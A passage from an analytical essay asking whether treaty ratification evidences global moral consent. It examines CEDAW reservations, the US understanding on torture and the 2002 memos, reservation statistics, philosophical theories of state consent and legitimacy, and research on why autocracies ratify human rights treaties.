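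That reply explains a state's legal duty better than its consent. Switzerland could leave and chose not to, but neither the ICCPR nor CEDAW has a withdrawal clause, so staying in them is weak evidence of consent. De Pauw also doubts that anyone but the state can know whether it would have joined without its reservation.

A state may leave a treaty rather than stay bound without its reservation. In 1998 Trinidad and Tobago left the protocol that lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee and rejoined the same day with a reservation excluding prisoners under sentence of death. In 1999 the Committee found the reservation invalid and agreed to hear a death-row prisoner's complaint. The government left the protocol again in 2000 and has not returned.

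The International Law Commission settled on a compromise in 2011. It presumes that a state with an invalid reservation is bound by the whole treaty unless it has made clear, expressly or by implication, that it did not want to be. This at least makes the outcome depend on the state's own intention, but presuming that a government would have agreed is not the same as obtaining its agreement.

### Discrimination against women

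CEDAW is the clearest example of how much a reservation can remove. Article 1 defines discrimination against women, and Article 2 contains the central duty to end it by changing constitutions, laws and customs. Article 16 requires equality in marriage and family life. Article 28 forbids reservations incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose, but does not name anyone to apply the test.

The United Nations' *Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination Against Women*, the official record of the treaty's 189 parties, gives the reservations in full. Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Bangladesh all appeal to Islamic law in theirs, but in quite different ways.

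| | Saudi Arabia | Bahrain | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles subject to Islamic law | All | 2, 15(4) and 16 | 2 and 16(1)(c) |
| What the government undertakes | To observe the treaty except where it contradicts Islamic law | To apply these articles "without breaching" Islamic law | Nothing under these articles, which it does not regard as binding |
| States that objected | 12 | 9 | 4 |

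Bangladesh's reservation is the bluntest and the easiest to understand. The government has declined the duties to end discrimination, under Article 2, and to give spouses equal rights during marriage and at divorce. It probably did not mean to reject everything in Article 2, since the Bangladeshi constitution promises women equal rights in public life. In 1997 the government withdrew two other parts of its original reservation, on family benefits and the guardianship of children.

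When Bahrain joined in 2002, it agreed to carry out Article 2, the treaty's central duty, only within the bounds of Islamic law. In 2016 it filed new wording to much the same effect, telling the UN that the changes were editorial and did not widen the original reservation. How much of the duty the reservation removes depends on what Bahraini authorities take Islamic law to require, which may change.

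Saudi Arabia's reservation has no defined limits, because it does not list the articles that Islamic law might override and Saudi authorities decide what Islamic law requires. Saudi Arabia also refuses to be bound by a clause on the nationality of children and another on court jurisdiction.

*Saudi Arabia CEDAW Reservations and Declarations*, on Bayefsky.com, lists the objections to the Saudi reservation, all of them from European governments. France complained that other parties had "absolutely no idea" which provisions the reservation affected or might affect in future. Denmark called the general reservation inadmissible and without effect in international law. Finland, Norway and Sweden declared that the treaty would apply between them and Saudi Arabia without the reservation.

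None of the twelve refused to treat Saudi Arabia as a party. This is a little surprising for France and the United Kingdom, which had argued in the 1990s that an incompatible reservation keeps a state out of the treaty. Both objected to the general reservation in 2001 without using the word "incompatible". They may have preferred a flawed party to no party. That is understandable, but such choices make the number of parties a poor measure of what states accept.

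The counts for the other two countries come from a UN table from the mid-2000s, *Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Discrimination against Women*, which has almost the same title as the current record. Bangladesh's four objectors were Germany, Mexico, the Netherlands and Sweden. Bangladesh joined in 1984, and De Pauw finds that states have grown more willing to object since then, so the low number doesn't show that governments found its reservation milder.

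During negotiations on the women's convention, Denmark proposed settling such cases with the rule in the convention on racial discrimination, under which a reservation fails if two-thirds of the parties object to it. With 189 parties to the women's convention, defeating Saudi Arabia's reservation would have taken 126 objections, far more than it received.

### How many states reserve on the central articles

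As of November 2025, 15 parties had reservations in force that name Article 2, and 27 had a reservation or declaration on Article 16. Twelve parties are in both groups, so 30 name at least one of the two articles. Saudi Arabia, Brunei, Pakistan and Tunisia name neither, but each has a general statement that puts its religious law or constitution ahead of the treaty and so could affect both articles. With these four, the count is 34, or 18% of all parties.

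The 27 states with statements on Article 16 have about 2.1 billion people, roughly a quarter of the world's population. Most of those people live in India, which declared that it would apply the article in line with its policy of not interfering in a community's personal affairs "without its initiative and consent". This means the Indian government declined to promise equality in marriage on behalf of religious communities that had not asked for it.

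The 27 statements differ greatly in importance. South Korea excludes only the equal right to choose a family name. Switzerland's statement concerns transitional rules on married couples' property, and Malta and Monaco reject any reading of the article that would require legal abortion. Singapore and Israel allow for the marriage laws of religious communities. Egypt's reservation covers equality throughout marriage and divorce.

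In 1998 the committee that monitors CEDAW declared all reservations to Article 16, which requires equality in marriage, incompatible with the treaty, whether a state made them for national, traditional, religious or cultural reasons. The committee's view is not binding. If it is right, the states with these reservations joined the treaty while rejecting a term they were not allowed to reject. Lawyers must then either bind them to that term against their stated will or treat them as non-parties.

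Egypt presents its reservation as consistent with equality, not as an exception to it. Under the rules it describes, a husband must pay bridal money to his wife, support her and make a payment at divorce, while she keeps full control of her own property. In return, a wife needs a judge's ruling to divorce and a husband does not. Egypt calls this an "equivalency of rights and duties" that "guarantees true equality between the spouses". The United Arab Emirates explains its reservation in similar terms.

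Many people will find the defence unpersuasive, since a dowry does not obviously compensate a wife who wants to leave and cannot persuade a judge. But Egypt is making a claim about what equality means. It holds that spouses can be equal while having different rights, and it ratified the treaty on that basis. A government that wrote "we know that this is discrimination and will continue it" would at least share the treaty's understanding of equality. A developer who counts Egypt among the states that accepted that understanding is counting a government that rejected it in writing.

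### The American definition of torture

Egypt disputes the meaning of equality only implicitly, but when the United States ratified the Convention against Torture in 1994, it explicitly supplied its own wording for what "torture" means, the moral term at the center of the treaty.

Article 1 of the convention defines torture as severe pain or suffering, physical or mental, that someone intentionally inflicts for a purpose such as getting information, punishing or intimidating. A public official has to inflict it, instigate it or acquiesce in it. The article excludes pain that arises only from lawful punishments, and it contains no separate test for mental suffering.

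The Senate attached its own account of the definition in 1990. It called this an understanding, meaning a statement of how a state reads a provision. A statement that narrows a provision works as a reservation whatever its author calls it, and this one narrows Article 1 in several ways. The torturer must have "specifically intended" to inflict severe pain or suffering. Mental suffering counts only if it amounts to prolonged mental harm, and only if that harm results from one of four causes:

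- inflicting or threatening severe physical pain
- using or threatening to use mind-altering drugs, or other procedures meant to disrupt the senses or personality profoundly
- threatening imminent death
- threatening to do any of these things to someone else

The government had a respectable reason for the change. The convention requires states to make torture a crime, and Justice Department officials told the Senate that "mental suffering" was too vague for a criminal law. A police officer should be able to know in advance what could send him to prison. The United States passed a criminal statute using the new wording in 1994, while some states that attached no understandings have passed no criminal statute on torture.

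In August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives binding legal advice within the executive branch, wrote a memo for the White House on how far interrogators could go. Jay Bybee signed it, and John Yoo did much of the drafting. The memo interpreted the 1994 statute and relied on each phrase the Senate had added to the ban to narrow it further.

| | Intent | Physical pain | Mental suffering |
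|---|---|---|---|
| Convention, Article 1 | Intentional | Severe | Severe |
| US understanding | Specific intent to cause severe pain or suffering | Severe | Prolonged mental harm from one of four causes |
| 2002 memo | Causing severe pain must be the precise objective | Like the pain of organ failure, impaired bodily function or even death | Harm lasting months or even years |

On the memo's reading, an interrogator who knew that he would cause severe pain but wanted only information might not have the required intent. The memo took its organ-failure standard for physical pain from American statutes on emergency medical care, not from the treaty or the understanding, so it would be unfair to blame the Senate for it. But the tests for intent and mental harm were based directly on the Senate's words.

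A second memo of the same date approved ten techniques for use on Abu Zubaydah, a CIA prisoner, including waterboarding and keeping him awake for up to eleven days. The lawyers reasoned in part that sleep deprivation would not cause prolonged mental harm. A chatbot asked whether keeping a prisoner awake for four nights is torture could therefore answer differently depending on whether it used the convention's definition or the one on which the United States ratified it.

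Yoo also argued, in a letter to the White House that day, that the understanding was in substance a valid reservation, so an interrogation lawful under the American statute could not breach the convention. He added that no international court could review American conduct in any case, because the United States had also entered a reservation to the clause giving the International Court of Justice jurisdiction over disputes.

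The Netherlands had taken the opposite view in 1996. It objected that the understanding seemed to restrict the definition of torture, and it considered American obligations unchanged. On either view, American ratification is not evidence that the United States agreed to Article 1. If the Dutch were right, the United States is bound by a definition that its Senate declined to accept as written, and if Yoo was right, it agreed to ban something narrower than what most other parties banned.

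The memo became public in June 2004, and the Justice Department withdrew it that month. A replacement memo in December opened by calling torture abhorrent to American law and values, and rejected the organ-failure standard. It kept the requirement of prolonged mental harm because that requirement is in the statute. The Senate's understanding is still in force.

All sides of this dispute condemned "torture" but disagreed about whether particular acts were torture. A developer who needs a definition has to answer that kind of question.

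### What counting reservations can show

Broadly, CEDAW and the American understanding are the worst cases, and most states accept most provisions of most treaties. Researchers have counted reservations to find out how far this holds. Separating reservations about courts from reservations about substance makes the counts easier to interpret.

Article 29 of CEDAW lets one party take another to arbitration or to the International Court of Justice, and the treaty expressly allows states to opt out of this provision. About forty parties have done so, more than have said anything about Article 16. For sixteen of them, including China, Brazil, Indonesia and Viet Nam, it is their only reservation. A government can believe in equality between the sexes and still not want foreign judges to decide disputes about it, so a raw tally would be misleading because it would make Article 29 look like the most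 controversial part of a treaty on women's rights.

Other statements have nothing to do with disagreement about women. Germany used its declaration to comment on the right of peoples to self-determination. France and Monaco want to keep national laws that favour women more than the treaty does. Around sixty parties have a reservation or declaration in force and nearly 130 have none, so about a third of the parties qualify their consent if every statement is counted. The share falls to the 18% given above if only statements affecting Articles 2 or 16 are included.

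A government's refusal to go to court is not evidence about what it thinks a word means, but procedural reservations can still do harm. As Yoo's letter shows, a state that narrows a definition and also keeps itself out of court makes its reading very hard to challenge.

Neumayer (2007), in *Qualified Ratification*, tested two explanations for reservations to six core human rights treaties. One is that states that care little for rights use reservations to escape their duties, in which case liberal democracies should have fewer of them. The other is that states use reservations because they expect to keep their promises, which would give liberal democracies more. Neumayer found that liberal democracies have more, which supports the second explanation. The count also included understandings and declarations, so it may group statements as mild as France's with ones as serious as the American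 definition of torture.

McKibben and Western (2018), in *'Reserved Ratification'*, ask why leaders ratify treaties that their policies do not match. They argue that leaders foresee how opponents, legislators or judges at home could use a treaty against them, and choose reservations to prevent it. In their data on human rights treaties registered with the UN, the kinds of domestic challenge a treaty posed for leaders helped to explain how states used reservations.

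Reservations look rare when counted by provision rather than by state. In *Reserving Rights*, Zvobgo, Sandholtz and Mulesky (2020) split ten core treaties into provisions, down to the paragraph, and recorded whether each state reserved on each one. An enlarged version of the dataset has 77,821 observations and 1,013 reservations, and the average rate across treaties is 1.3%.

It would probably be wrong to conclude that states accept nearly 99% of what they sign. The analysis leaves out reservations to a treaty as a whole, such as Saudi Arabia's general reservation, and the average gives uncontroversial paragraphs the same weight as those that matter most. Zvobgo and colleagues find that states reserve more often on demanding provisions, meaning strong and precise ones that require a government to act at home. For CEDAW, 8% of the parties have reservations naming Article 2 and 14% have a statement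 on Article 16. These rates are low but many times the average reservation rate, and they concern the passages a developer would most want to take a meaning from.

### Partial agreement or serious agreement

A reservation can support the argument from ratification as well as weaken it. A government that rejects one clause of a treaty has presumably read the others and is willing to accept them. Kuwait, for example, explains that it reserves on the nationality of children because its law gives a child the father's nationality. That careful explanation is some reason to take the rest of Kuwait's consent seriously. Neumayer's result supports this reading, as does the fact that common-law countries, many of which have strong courts, reserve more often than civil-law countries.

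A ratification with no reservations may be weaker evidence of consent than it seems. A government whose judges never rule against it can accept every word of a treaty with little risk of being held to it, so it doesn't need reservations.

The favourable reading fits a narrow reservation with a stated reason, but not a general reservation, which does not make clear which obligations the state takes seriously. It is also doubtful for reservations to the central articles of CEDAW, because the states that make them tend to have worse records on women's rights than other parties. The simpler explanation is that these states object to what the articles require.

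Even where the favourable reading fits, it supports only a weaker version of the second step, namely that a state that ratifies accepts the text apart from its reservations. That is enough for a great many provisions, since few or no states have entered reservations to them. It is not enough for equality in marriage or, at least for the United States, for the definition of torture. Accepting a provision without a reservation also does not settle how a state reads its terms, which the committees that monitor the treaties often have to interpret later.

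Some states have withdrawn or narrowed their reservations. Algeria withdrew its reservation on children's nationality in 2009 and another, on women's freedom to choose where they live, in November 2025. In 2014 Mauritania narrowed its reservation from the whole of CEDAW to two provisions. One could naturally read these changes as a sign that moral agreement is spreading.

The pattern of withdrawals suggests that outside pressure also plays a part. By 2014, governments had lodged 597 objections to reservations across nine human rights treaties, with the Netherlands, Sweden, Germany, Finland and Norway objecting most often. Each objection to a reservation after the first raised the estimated chance of withdrawal by about one percentage point, and that chance was about twelve points higher in years when the treaty's committee was reviewing the state. These statistical associations cannot show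 governments' private reasons for withdrawing. But if governments withdraw reservations partly to satisfy other governments, a withdrawal is weak evidence that anyone in the country has changed their mind.

North Korea had reservations to CEDAW's provisions on abolishing discriminatory laws and customs and on the nationality of children, and at least eleven European governments objected. In 2015 it withdrew both, keeping only its reservation on taking disputes to court. North Korea now formally accepts more of CEDAW than the United Kingdom, which still has reservations or declarations on subjects that include pensions, the armed forces and succession to the throne.

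## When a state's consent can count as its people's

The third step of the argument from ratification is that a government's consent counts as the consent of its people. This treats Norway and North Korea alike. It is plausible that Norwegians agreed to CEDAW when Norway ratified it in 1981, but few people would say that North Koreans agreed to it when their government withdrew two of its reservations in 2015. Philosophers of international law disagree about how much this difference matters.

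Most of these philosophers are asking when international rules have legitimacy, or a right to govern, which is a slightly different question. Consent is one possible source of that right, and there may be others. A philosopher can therefore hold that a treaty rightly binds a whole country even though nobody there consented to it.

An invented treaty makes their answers easier to compare. It forbids discrimination against older people and counts compulsory retirement as discrimination, which many people would dispute. Three states ratify it without reservations:

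- In a democracy of 20 million people, an elected parliament debates the treaty and approves it.
- In a monarchy of 30 million, the king decides, but he first consults assemblies that speak for regions, trades, religious communities and the old, and he answers their objections in public.
- In a country of 50 million, army officers who seized power five years ago have closed the parliament. Their foreign minister sends the ratification to the UN, and most citizens never hear of it.

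### Why every state's consent might be enough

The three ratifications are equally valid in law. Besson (2016), in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making*, links this idea to a 1927 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice, which held that the rules binding states "emanate from their own free will". For legal purposes, a state's will is whatever its government expresses. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call the matching philosophical view the pedigree view. On this view, an international institution is legitimate if states created it by consent, following the recognised procedures.

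The view has better reasons behind it than legal habit, including sovereign equality, the principle that no state ranks above another in law. If only some governments could speak for their countries, somebody would have to decide which ones, and such decisions have a poor record. Nineteenth-century European lawyers reserved full legal standing for "civilised" nations, which made it easier to justify unequal treaties and colonial conquest.

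Requiring a government's consent before a rule binds its country also protects weak states, because it gives them a way to resist strong ones. Padmanabhan (2014) makes a related argument from human rights law in *The Human Rights Justification for Consent*. Peoples have a right to self-determination, meaning collective control over their political, economic, social and cultural development, and expanding a state's human rights obligations without its consent is in tension with that right.

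Counting every government's consent can even help the people whom a government mistreats. A rule that dictators cannot bind their states would have helped Augusto Pinochet, whose military regime ratified the Convention against Torture for Chile in 1988. Eleven years later, when he was under arrest in London, Britain's highest court relied on the convention in ruling that Britain could extradite him to Spain on torture charges.

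These are good reasons to hold the officers in the invented case to their ratification, and to stop other countries from making law for their country without it. But they don't show that 50 million people agreed to anything. Hospitals often ask for a relative's signature before operating on an unconscious patient. This helps protect the patient from reckless surgeons, but it doesn't mean the patient has agreed to the operation. It also gives the patient little protection if the relative is the person who knocked them out.

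### Governments with no right to consent

Buchanan and Keohane reject the pedigree view because many states are undemocratic and systematically violate their citizens' rights. Such states are illegitimate, so their consent cannot make anything else legitimate, "for the simple reason that there is no legitimacy to transfer". Similarly, a car thief's signature on a bill of sale may be genuine, but it does not make the buyer the owner.

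A defender of the pedigree view can accept this and still insist on every state's consent as a safeguard for weak countries. Buchanan and Keohane answer that this safeguard doesn't justify letting tyrannies veto valuable institutions. They add that weak states are the majority in international bodies and generally have more to fear from powerful states acting outside them. They may underrate how much a small country values being able to say no. But even if the defender is right, a veto over new rules is only a safeguard and doesn't establish the people's agreement, which the argument from ratification requires.

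A more promising defence is that an unelected government may still have its people's support, as some probably do. The officers might be popular, and their citizens might be glad of a treaty on old age. But the evidence of agreement would then be the popularity of the officers or of the treaty. Someone would have to establish that separately, because the officers could ratify the treaty even if everyone in the country hated them and the treaty.

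The transfer objection raises a further problem for basing human rights on consent. To discount the officers' consent because they violate their citizens' rights, one must already know what those rights are. Buchanan and Keohane rely on a short list they consider least controversial: physical security, freedom from slavery and forced occupations, and subsistence. That list cannot get its standing from ratification, since it is used to decide whose ratification counts. One could reply that the short list determines who may consent, and consent then determines everything else, including whether compulsory retirement is discrimination. This avoids the circularity, but consent is then no longer the basis of the most important rights.

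### Why a democracy's consent may fall short

Buchanan and Keohane find it much more plausible that only democracies can consent for their people than that all states can, but they still think a democracy's consent is not enough. They have in mind bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), so their reasons need some adjusting for human rights treaties.

Pressure can undermine a state's consent. A weak democracy that stays out of the WTO suffers so much that joining is hardly voluntary. The pressure to join human rights treaties is weaker, since a country outside CEDAW can still export its goods, although aid and trade preferences sometimes depend on ratification.

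The distance between voters and decisions is more serious. Even within one country, officials do a great deal that no voter has approved, and an international body adds more steps between them. Under a human rights treaty, citizens elect a parliament, the parliament approves the text, the government helps to elect a committee of experts, and twenty years later the committee publishes its reading of a disputed word. Buchanan and Keohane say that at some point in such a sequence the influence of the popular will becomes "merely nominal". In the invented democracy, the vote in parliament is quite good evidence that the voters' representatives accepted the text, but much weaker evidence that the voters accept whatever a committee later takes it to require.

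A democracy's consent also doesn't represent foreigners whom the rules affect, because its government answers to its own voters. This matters little while a treaty governs only how each state treats the people under its control, but it matters a good deal once someone uses the treaty to settle what "discrimination" means for everyone. The consent of the invented democracy's 20 million citizens would then support a definition that also applies to the 80 million people in the other two countries.

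Buchanan and Keohane conclude that international institutions normally need the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights. They add that an institution must not persist in serious injustice, and that outsiders must be able to scrutinise it and press for changes in its goals. They do not ask for a world democracy, because there is no global public that could run one.

### Besson: consent as an exception

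Besson goes further and argues that international law does not get its authority from consent, even when the consenting state is a democracy. One argument comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. If treaties bind states only because states agreed to them, some rule must make agreements binding. That rule cannot rest on another agreement, because something would then have to make that agreement binding too. Another argument comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who observed that people can consent to do wrong, so consent alone cannot show that anyone ought to obey.

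Besson holds that international law gets its authority mainly from its ability to coordinate states. States often disagree in good faith about a moral matter on which they still have a duty to act together, and in those cases one common rule is better than none. She applies this reasoning to human rights as well as trade.

Consent matters in Besson's account because a democracy can withhold it. A rule that would otherwise bind everyone does not morally bind a democratic state that refuses it. There is no world parliament in which the citizens of a small democracy could vote, so their state's equal right to refuse is the best available way of giving them an equal voice. Besson admits that this gives people only imperfect equality, since states with very different populations, such as Tuvalu and India, have the same right to refuse.

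Only democracies can use the exception, since it exists to protect the equal voice of citizens and other governments don't give their citizens one. If the officers had refused the treaty on old age, their refusal would not have freed their country from it, as long as the treaty deserved authority on other grounds. They did ratify it, but their ratification adds little to the moral case for obeying it. The same probably goes for the king.

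Even a democracy cannot use the exception to escape absolute duties such as the ban on torture. Its consent must also be free, fair and informed. Because of these limits, Besson accepts that a human rights body may sometimes disregard a state's invalid reservation and still hold the state to the treaty, a practice that the United States, Britain and France attacked in the 1990s. On her account, such a state may have had no right to refuse the duty.

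The obvious objection is that this is unfair to people under bad governments, who have no say at home and whose country could be bound by foreign rules without anyone's agreement. Some former colonies would also lose a protection that their former rulers keep. Besson can answer that a dictator's refusal never gave the people a voice, and that a rule must still meet the conditions for authority before it binds anyone. She also treats democracy as a matter of degree and would take the minimum standard from international practice. These replies are convincing, but they don't settle who would apply the standard, and powerful democracies would probably end up doing so.

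If Besson is right, the hypothetical democracy gave up a chance to be exempt from the rule when it ratified. Giving up that chance is closer to not objecting to the rule than to authorising it, and it is less than "global consent" suggests.

### Christiano: a fair association of representative states

In *Legitimacy and the International Trade Regime*, Christiano (2015) gives consent a larger role. He calls a way of making decisions legitimate if it can create duties whatever the decision is. Someone who promises to meet a friend for lunch has a duty to go because they promised, whether or not lunch was a good idea. A state's consent to a treaty can create duties in the same way.

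The consent of *states* matters because the state is by far the most important means of making large political organisations answer to ordinary people. Any say people have in international law at present will mostly come through their governments. Christiano rejects majority voting as an alternative because one vote per state would ignore population, while voting by population would let China's citizens outvote Vietnam's on any rule the two countries shared and would threaten the integrity of Vietnam's political system.

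Christiano therefore favours a voluntary association of states that are highly representative of their people, which in practice mostly means democratic, and that negotiate fairly. Fair negotiation requires more than the absence of force and fraud, since a rich country can take appalling advantage of a poor one without either. In *Replies to David Alvarez, David Lefkowitz, and Michael Blake*, Christiano (2016) describes the ideal as roughly equal bargaining power, or power in proportion to population and to what each country has at stake. He accepts that nobody can fully achieve this yet, and suggests open conferences and coalitions of poorer states as partial remedies.

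The fairness condition is hard to reconcile with the way many states join human rights treaties. Andorra was not a UN member when the General Assembly adopted the ICESCR in 1966, so it had no part in negotiating the text it ratified in 2026. A latecomer can accept the text, enter reservations or stay out. That choice may be fair if staying out has few drawbacks, but it does not give the state an equal say in the treaty's content.

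Christiano also limits the right to refuse. Some aims are morally compulsory for the whole world: peace, protection from serious and widespread human rights violations, relief of severe poverty, a decent trading system and the avoidance of environmental catastrophe. States may reasonably disagree about how to pursue these aims, and experiments help to show which methods work. A state that refuses a treaty in good faith and offers a workable alternative therefore stays free of it. A refusal loses this protection if it is:

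- irrational, for example because it denies what nearly all climate scientists believe
- unscrupulous, because the state wants to benefit from other countries' efforts without contributing
- self-defeating, like insisting on a different rule of the road from everyone else's

Other states may then pressure the refusing state, and in some cases even coerce it. A government that rejected the treaty on old age because it thought compulsory retirement opened up jobs for the young would very likely keep its protection from such pressure, since reasonable people hold that view. A government that refused to join any effort against mass killing would lose that protection. But even justified pressure does not turn a refusal into consent, so if a state ratifies because others have rightly coerced it, its ratification is poor evidence of worldwide agreement.

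Christiano's model requires consent to be passed on twice, from individuals to states and from states to international bodies. Álvarez, in *Democratic Legitimacy, International Institutions and Cosmopolitan Disaggregation*, calls this a double aggregation and doubts that it works, because democracies favour their own citizens. Christiano concedes that rich democracies have failed poor countries badly, but denies that this is inevitable. Voters sometimes care about foreigners, as some Vietnam War protesters did.

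Christiano himself accepts a more serious objection to the argument from ratification. *Legitimate Political Authority in International Institutions*, a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry he co-wrote, notes that the most important global treaties almost unavoidably include undemocratic governments. It says that, by his standard, the current system is "not very legitimate though it may have some legitimacy". Existing treaties only partly fit his account of fairly negotiated consent.

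### Raz and Tasioulas: authority without consent

Many philosophers think that a treaty can rightly bind a country whose people never had a say. The best-known account starts from Raz's general theory of authority. Lefkowitz (2016) sets out this theory as two conditions in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*. First, an authority must help people act on reasons they already have, so that they do better by following its directions than their own judgment. Second, getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself.

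A patient who takes antibiotics as the pharmacist directs will probably treat her infection better than if she worked out the dose herself, and she has little reason to value making that choice. A matchmaker might be just as good at predicting happy marriages, but most people would still want to choose their own spouse, so the matchmaker meets the first condition but not the second.

The philosopher John Tasioulas applies Raz's theory to international law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of International Law* explains that the law's authority can therefore vary by field and by state. *State Consent and the Legitimacy of International Law* (2023) defends a similar test, under which states have a duty to obey if they will realise justice better that way than by acting on their own judgment. Under this test, consent is valuable mainly when it produces rules that pass.

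Surprisingly, the theory could give the treaty more authority over the officers' country, whose people had no say, than over the democracy, whose people had the most say of the three. The officers have probably never thought much about the old, so they might well treat older people better by following the treaty. The democracy's parliament, however, may have studied retirement more carefully than the diplomats who wrote the text.

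Christiano offers a counterexample to Raz, adapted from the philosopher Bernard Williams. George is a chemist who opposes the Nazis. They ask him to run a chemical weapons factory, and he accepts because a committed Nazi would run it more efficiently. To keep the post, he has to treat their orders as authoritative, and doing so slows production. George therefore acts better on his own reasons by deferring to the Nazis, but they plainly have no rightful authority over him.

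Lefkowitz replies to a similar objection about deeply unjust states. The subjects of such a state may have reason to comply with it, but no reason to believe it knows better than they do what justice requires. International institutions can give people that reason by respecting basic rights and opening themselves to scrutiny, much as Buchanan and Keohane propose. Lefkowitz's reply is a reason not to trust the Nazis' moral judgment, but it does not fully answer George's case, because George never trusted their judgment.

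Raz's theory could still justify holding all three states to the treaty, and perhaps a developer's use of the treaty's definition, without any claim that people agreed. The number of ratifications would at most be a sign that the text draws on many countries' experience. Someone who wants a well-considered definition may be content with that, but would then have to defend the definition on its merits.

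### Rawls: representation through consultation

Apart from the pedigree view, these accounts give little reason to count the monarchy's consent as its people's. John Rawls, whose idea of an overlapping consensus Gabriel borrows for AI, offers an account that does include such a state. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls asks which principles liberal societies would agree on for their dealings with one another, then argues that some non-liberal societies, which he calls decent peoples, would accept the same principles. His example is an imagined Muslim country, Kazanistan.

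A decent people does not attack its neighbours, and its laws protect basic human rights and aim at the common good. Its members need not have equal votes, but its rulers must consult them. Every person belongs to a group represented by a body that includes some of the group's members. People may dissent, and officials must answer them seriously. The invented king appears to meet this standard. The officers fail it even if their rule is mild, because they give their people no meaningful part in decisions.

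Rawls describes what a people's representatives *would* accept, not what a government has ratified. Still, if consultation is enough for the king's envoy to speak for his people in choosing principles, it is presumably enough for ratifying a treaty too.

One objection is that consulting people does not give them a share in the decision. If a woman's group advises against the treaty and her king ratifies it anyway, she gets an explanation, whereas a citizen whose party loses a vote in parliament at least had a vote of equal weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Rawls treats decent governments as legitimate even when they deny free speech or discriminate by sex or religion. It also reports the criticism that Rawls's scheme is parochial because he takes his standard of reasonableness from liberal democratic culture.

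Rawls defends his view by appealing to toleration. He argues that if liberal societies refused to treat any other kind of society as an equal, they would deny respect to peoples who have done nothing to forfeit it. The point is serious, and it fits the worry about "civilised" nations. But real governments may find his standard harder to meet than it sounds. When Saudi Arabia joined CEDAW in 2000, its consultative assembly had no women members, so by Rawls's own rule the kingdom had not properly consulted the people the treaty was about.

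Rawls shortens the list of human rights to find principles that decent peoples could accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, his list leaves out free speech, equality regardless of sex or religion, and rights to health, work and an adequate standard of living. He can count more governments as speaking for their peoples only because the agreement covers far fewer rights than the treaties do.

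### Whose people have consented

The accounts give very different results for the same three ratifications. The last column shows the largest share of the 100 million people who could count as consenting under each account.

| View | Democracy (20 million) | Monarchy (30 million) | Military regime (50 million) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedigree view | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| Buchanan and Keohane | In part, through a long chain | Probably not | No | 20% |
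| Besson | Yes, by not using the right to refuse | Probably not | No | 20% |
| Christiano | Yes, if the negotiation was fair | Probably not | No | 20% |
| Raz and Tasioulas | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | None required |
| Rawls | Yes | Yes, through consultation | No | 50% |

The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group, classified 88 countries as democracies and 91 as autocracies in 2024, and found that 72% of the world's people lived in the autocracies. Many would dispute its classification of India as an autocracy, and counting India as a democracy would lower the figure to about 54%. So if only democracies can consent for their people, ratification by every state would carry the consent of between about 28% and 46% of humanity, depending on how India is classified.

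Those figures cover governments as they are now, but many states ratified under different ones. Poland's communist government ratified the ICCPR in 1977. After communist rule ended, Poland kept the treaty and in 1991 agreed to let individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, which is fairly good evidence of fresh consent. In Venezuela, an elected government ratified the ICCPR in 1978, but later governments have made elections much less free. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states might periodically reaffirm the treaties behind international institutions to keep consent current, but none of the UN's human rights treaties requires this.

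## Why authoritarian governments ratify

The army officers in the invented case had no right to speak for their 50 million citizens, but their ratification might still indicate what those citizens believe. If unelected governments usually join treaties because they or their publics agree with the contents, ratification is decent evidence of agreement even where nobody authorised it. Political scientists have spent more than twenty years studying why such governments join human rights treaties, mainly the Convention against Torture (CAT), and their answers mostly count against this defence of the third step.

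### How many people live under autocracy

*Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute's annual survey (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, including a few territories such as Hong Kong and Somaliland. Some cases are close to the line between autocracy and democracy, so the number of autocracies could be anywhere from 84 to 105.

About 6 billion people, or 74% of the world's population, live in autocracies. Our World in Data, using the same V-Dem classification, counts India's 1.4 billion people among those who have recently lost democratic rights. Moving India to the democratic side would cut the autocratic share to about 57%, which is still a majority. Nord and colleagues call India an electoral autocracy and don't consider it a borderline case. In an electoral autocracy, several parties compete for power, but without enough freedom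 of speech and association or fair enough elections.

About 2.3 billion people, 28% of the world's population, live in closed autocracies such as China, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, which hold no multiparty elections for the people who run the country. Nearly all of these states have joined the Convention against Torture (CAT), although their governments cannot cite even a flawed election as their authority to do so.

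### Whoever governs can bind the state

A government that controls a state can generally bind it, however it came to power. The classic case concerns Federico Tinoco, who seized power in Costa Rica in January 1917 and fell in 1919. The next government cancelled his contracts. Britain had never recognised Tinoco, but it brought claims on behalf of a bank and an oil company that had dealt with him. In 1923 the arbitrator, the American chief justice William Howard Taft, ruled that Tinoco had actually governed the country and so could bind it, but rejected much of the British claim on other grounds.

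The rule has a sensible purpose. If a state could disown its dictators' agreements, nobody could safely make a treaty with a dictatorship, and every new government could escape old debts by calling its predecessor illegitimate. But under the rule, a government's power to consent doesn't depend on any connection with the public. On Taft's reasoning, Tinoco could bind Costa Ricans because he controlled the country, even though he had taken it by force.

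Controlling a country is not always enough in practice to sign treaties for it, because other governments and the UN also decide whose signature to accept. The Khmer Rouge could sign the ICCPR for Cambodia after losing the capital because they still held the country's UN seat. Afghanistan, too, is now governed by one group and represented at the UN by another.

### Do governments that torture ratify more?

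In 2002 the American legal scholar Oona Hathaway published *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, one of the first large statistical tests of human rights treaties. It covered genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation in 166 countries over nearly forty years. For torture, Hathaway read the US State Department's annual reports and scored each country on a five-point scale. She then tested whether countries that had ratified a treaty behaved better than those that had not, adjusting for factors such as wealth, war and democracy.

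Hathaway found that no human rights treaty she studied was reliably associated with better practices across all countries, and several were associated with worse ones. She argued that governments get credit for the position they take by ratifying, but rarely face consequences for breaking their commitments because monitoring is weak. A government can even ratify to relieve pressure for real reform.

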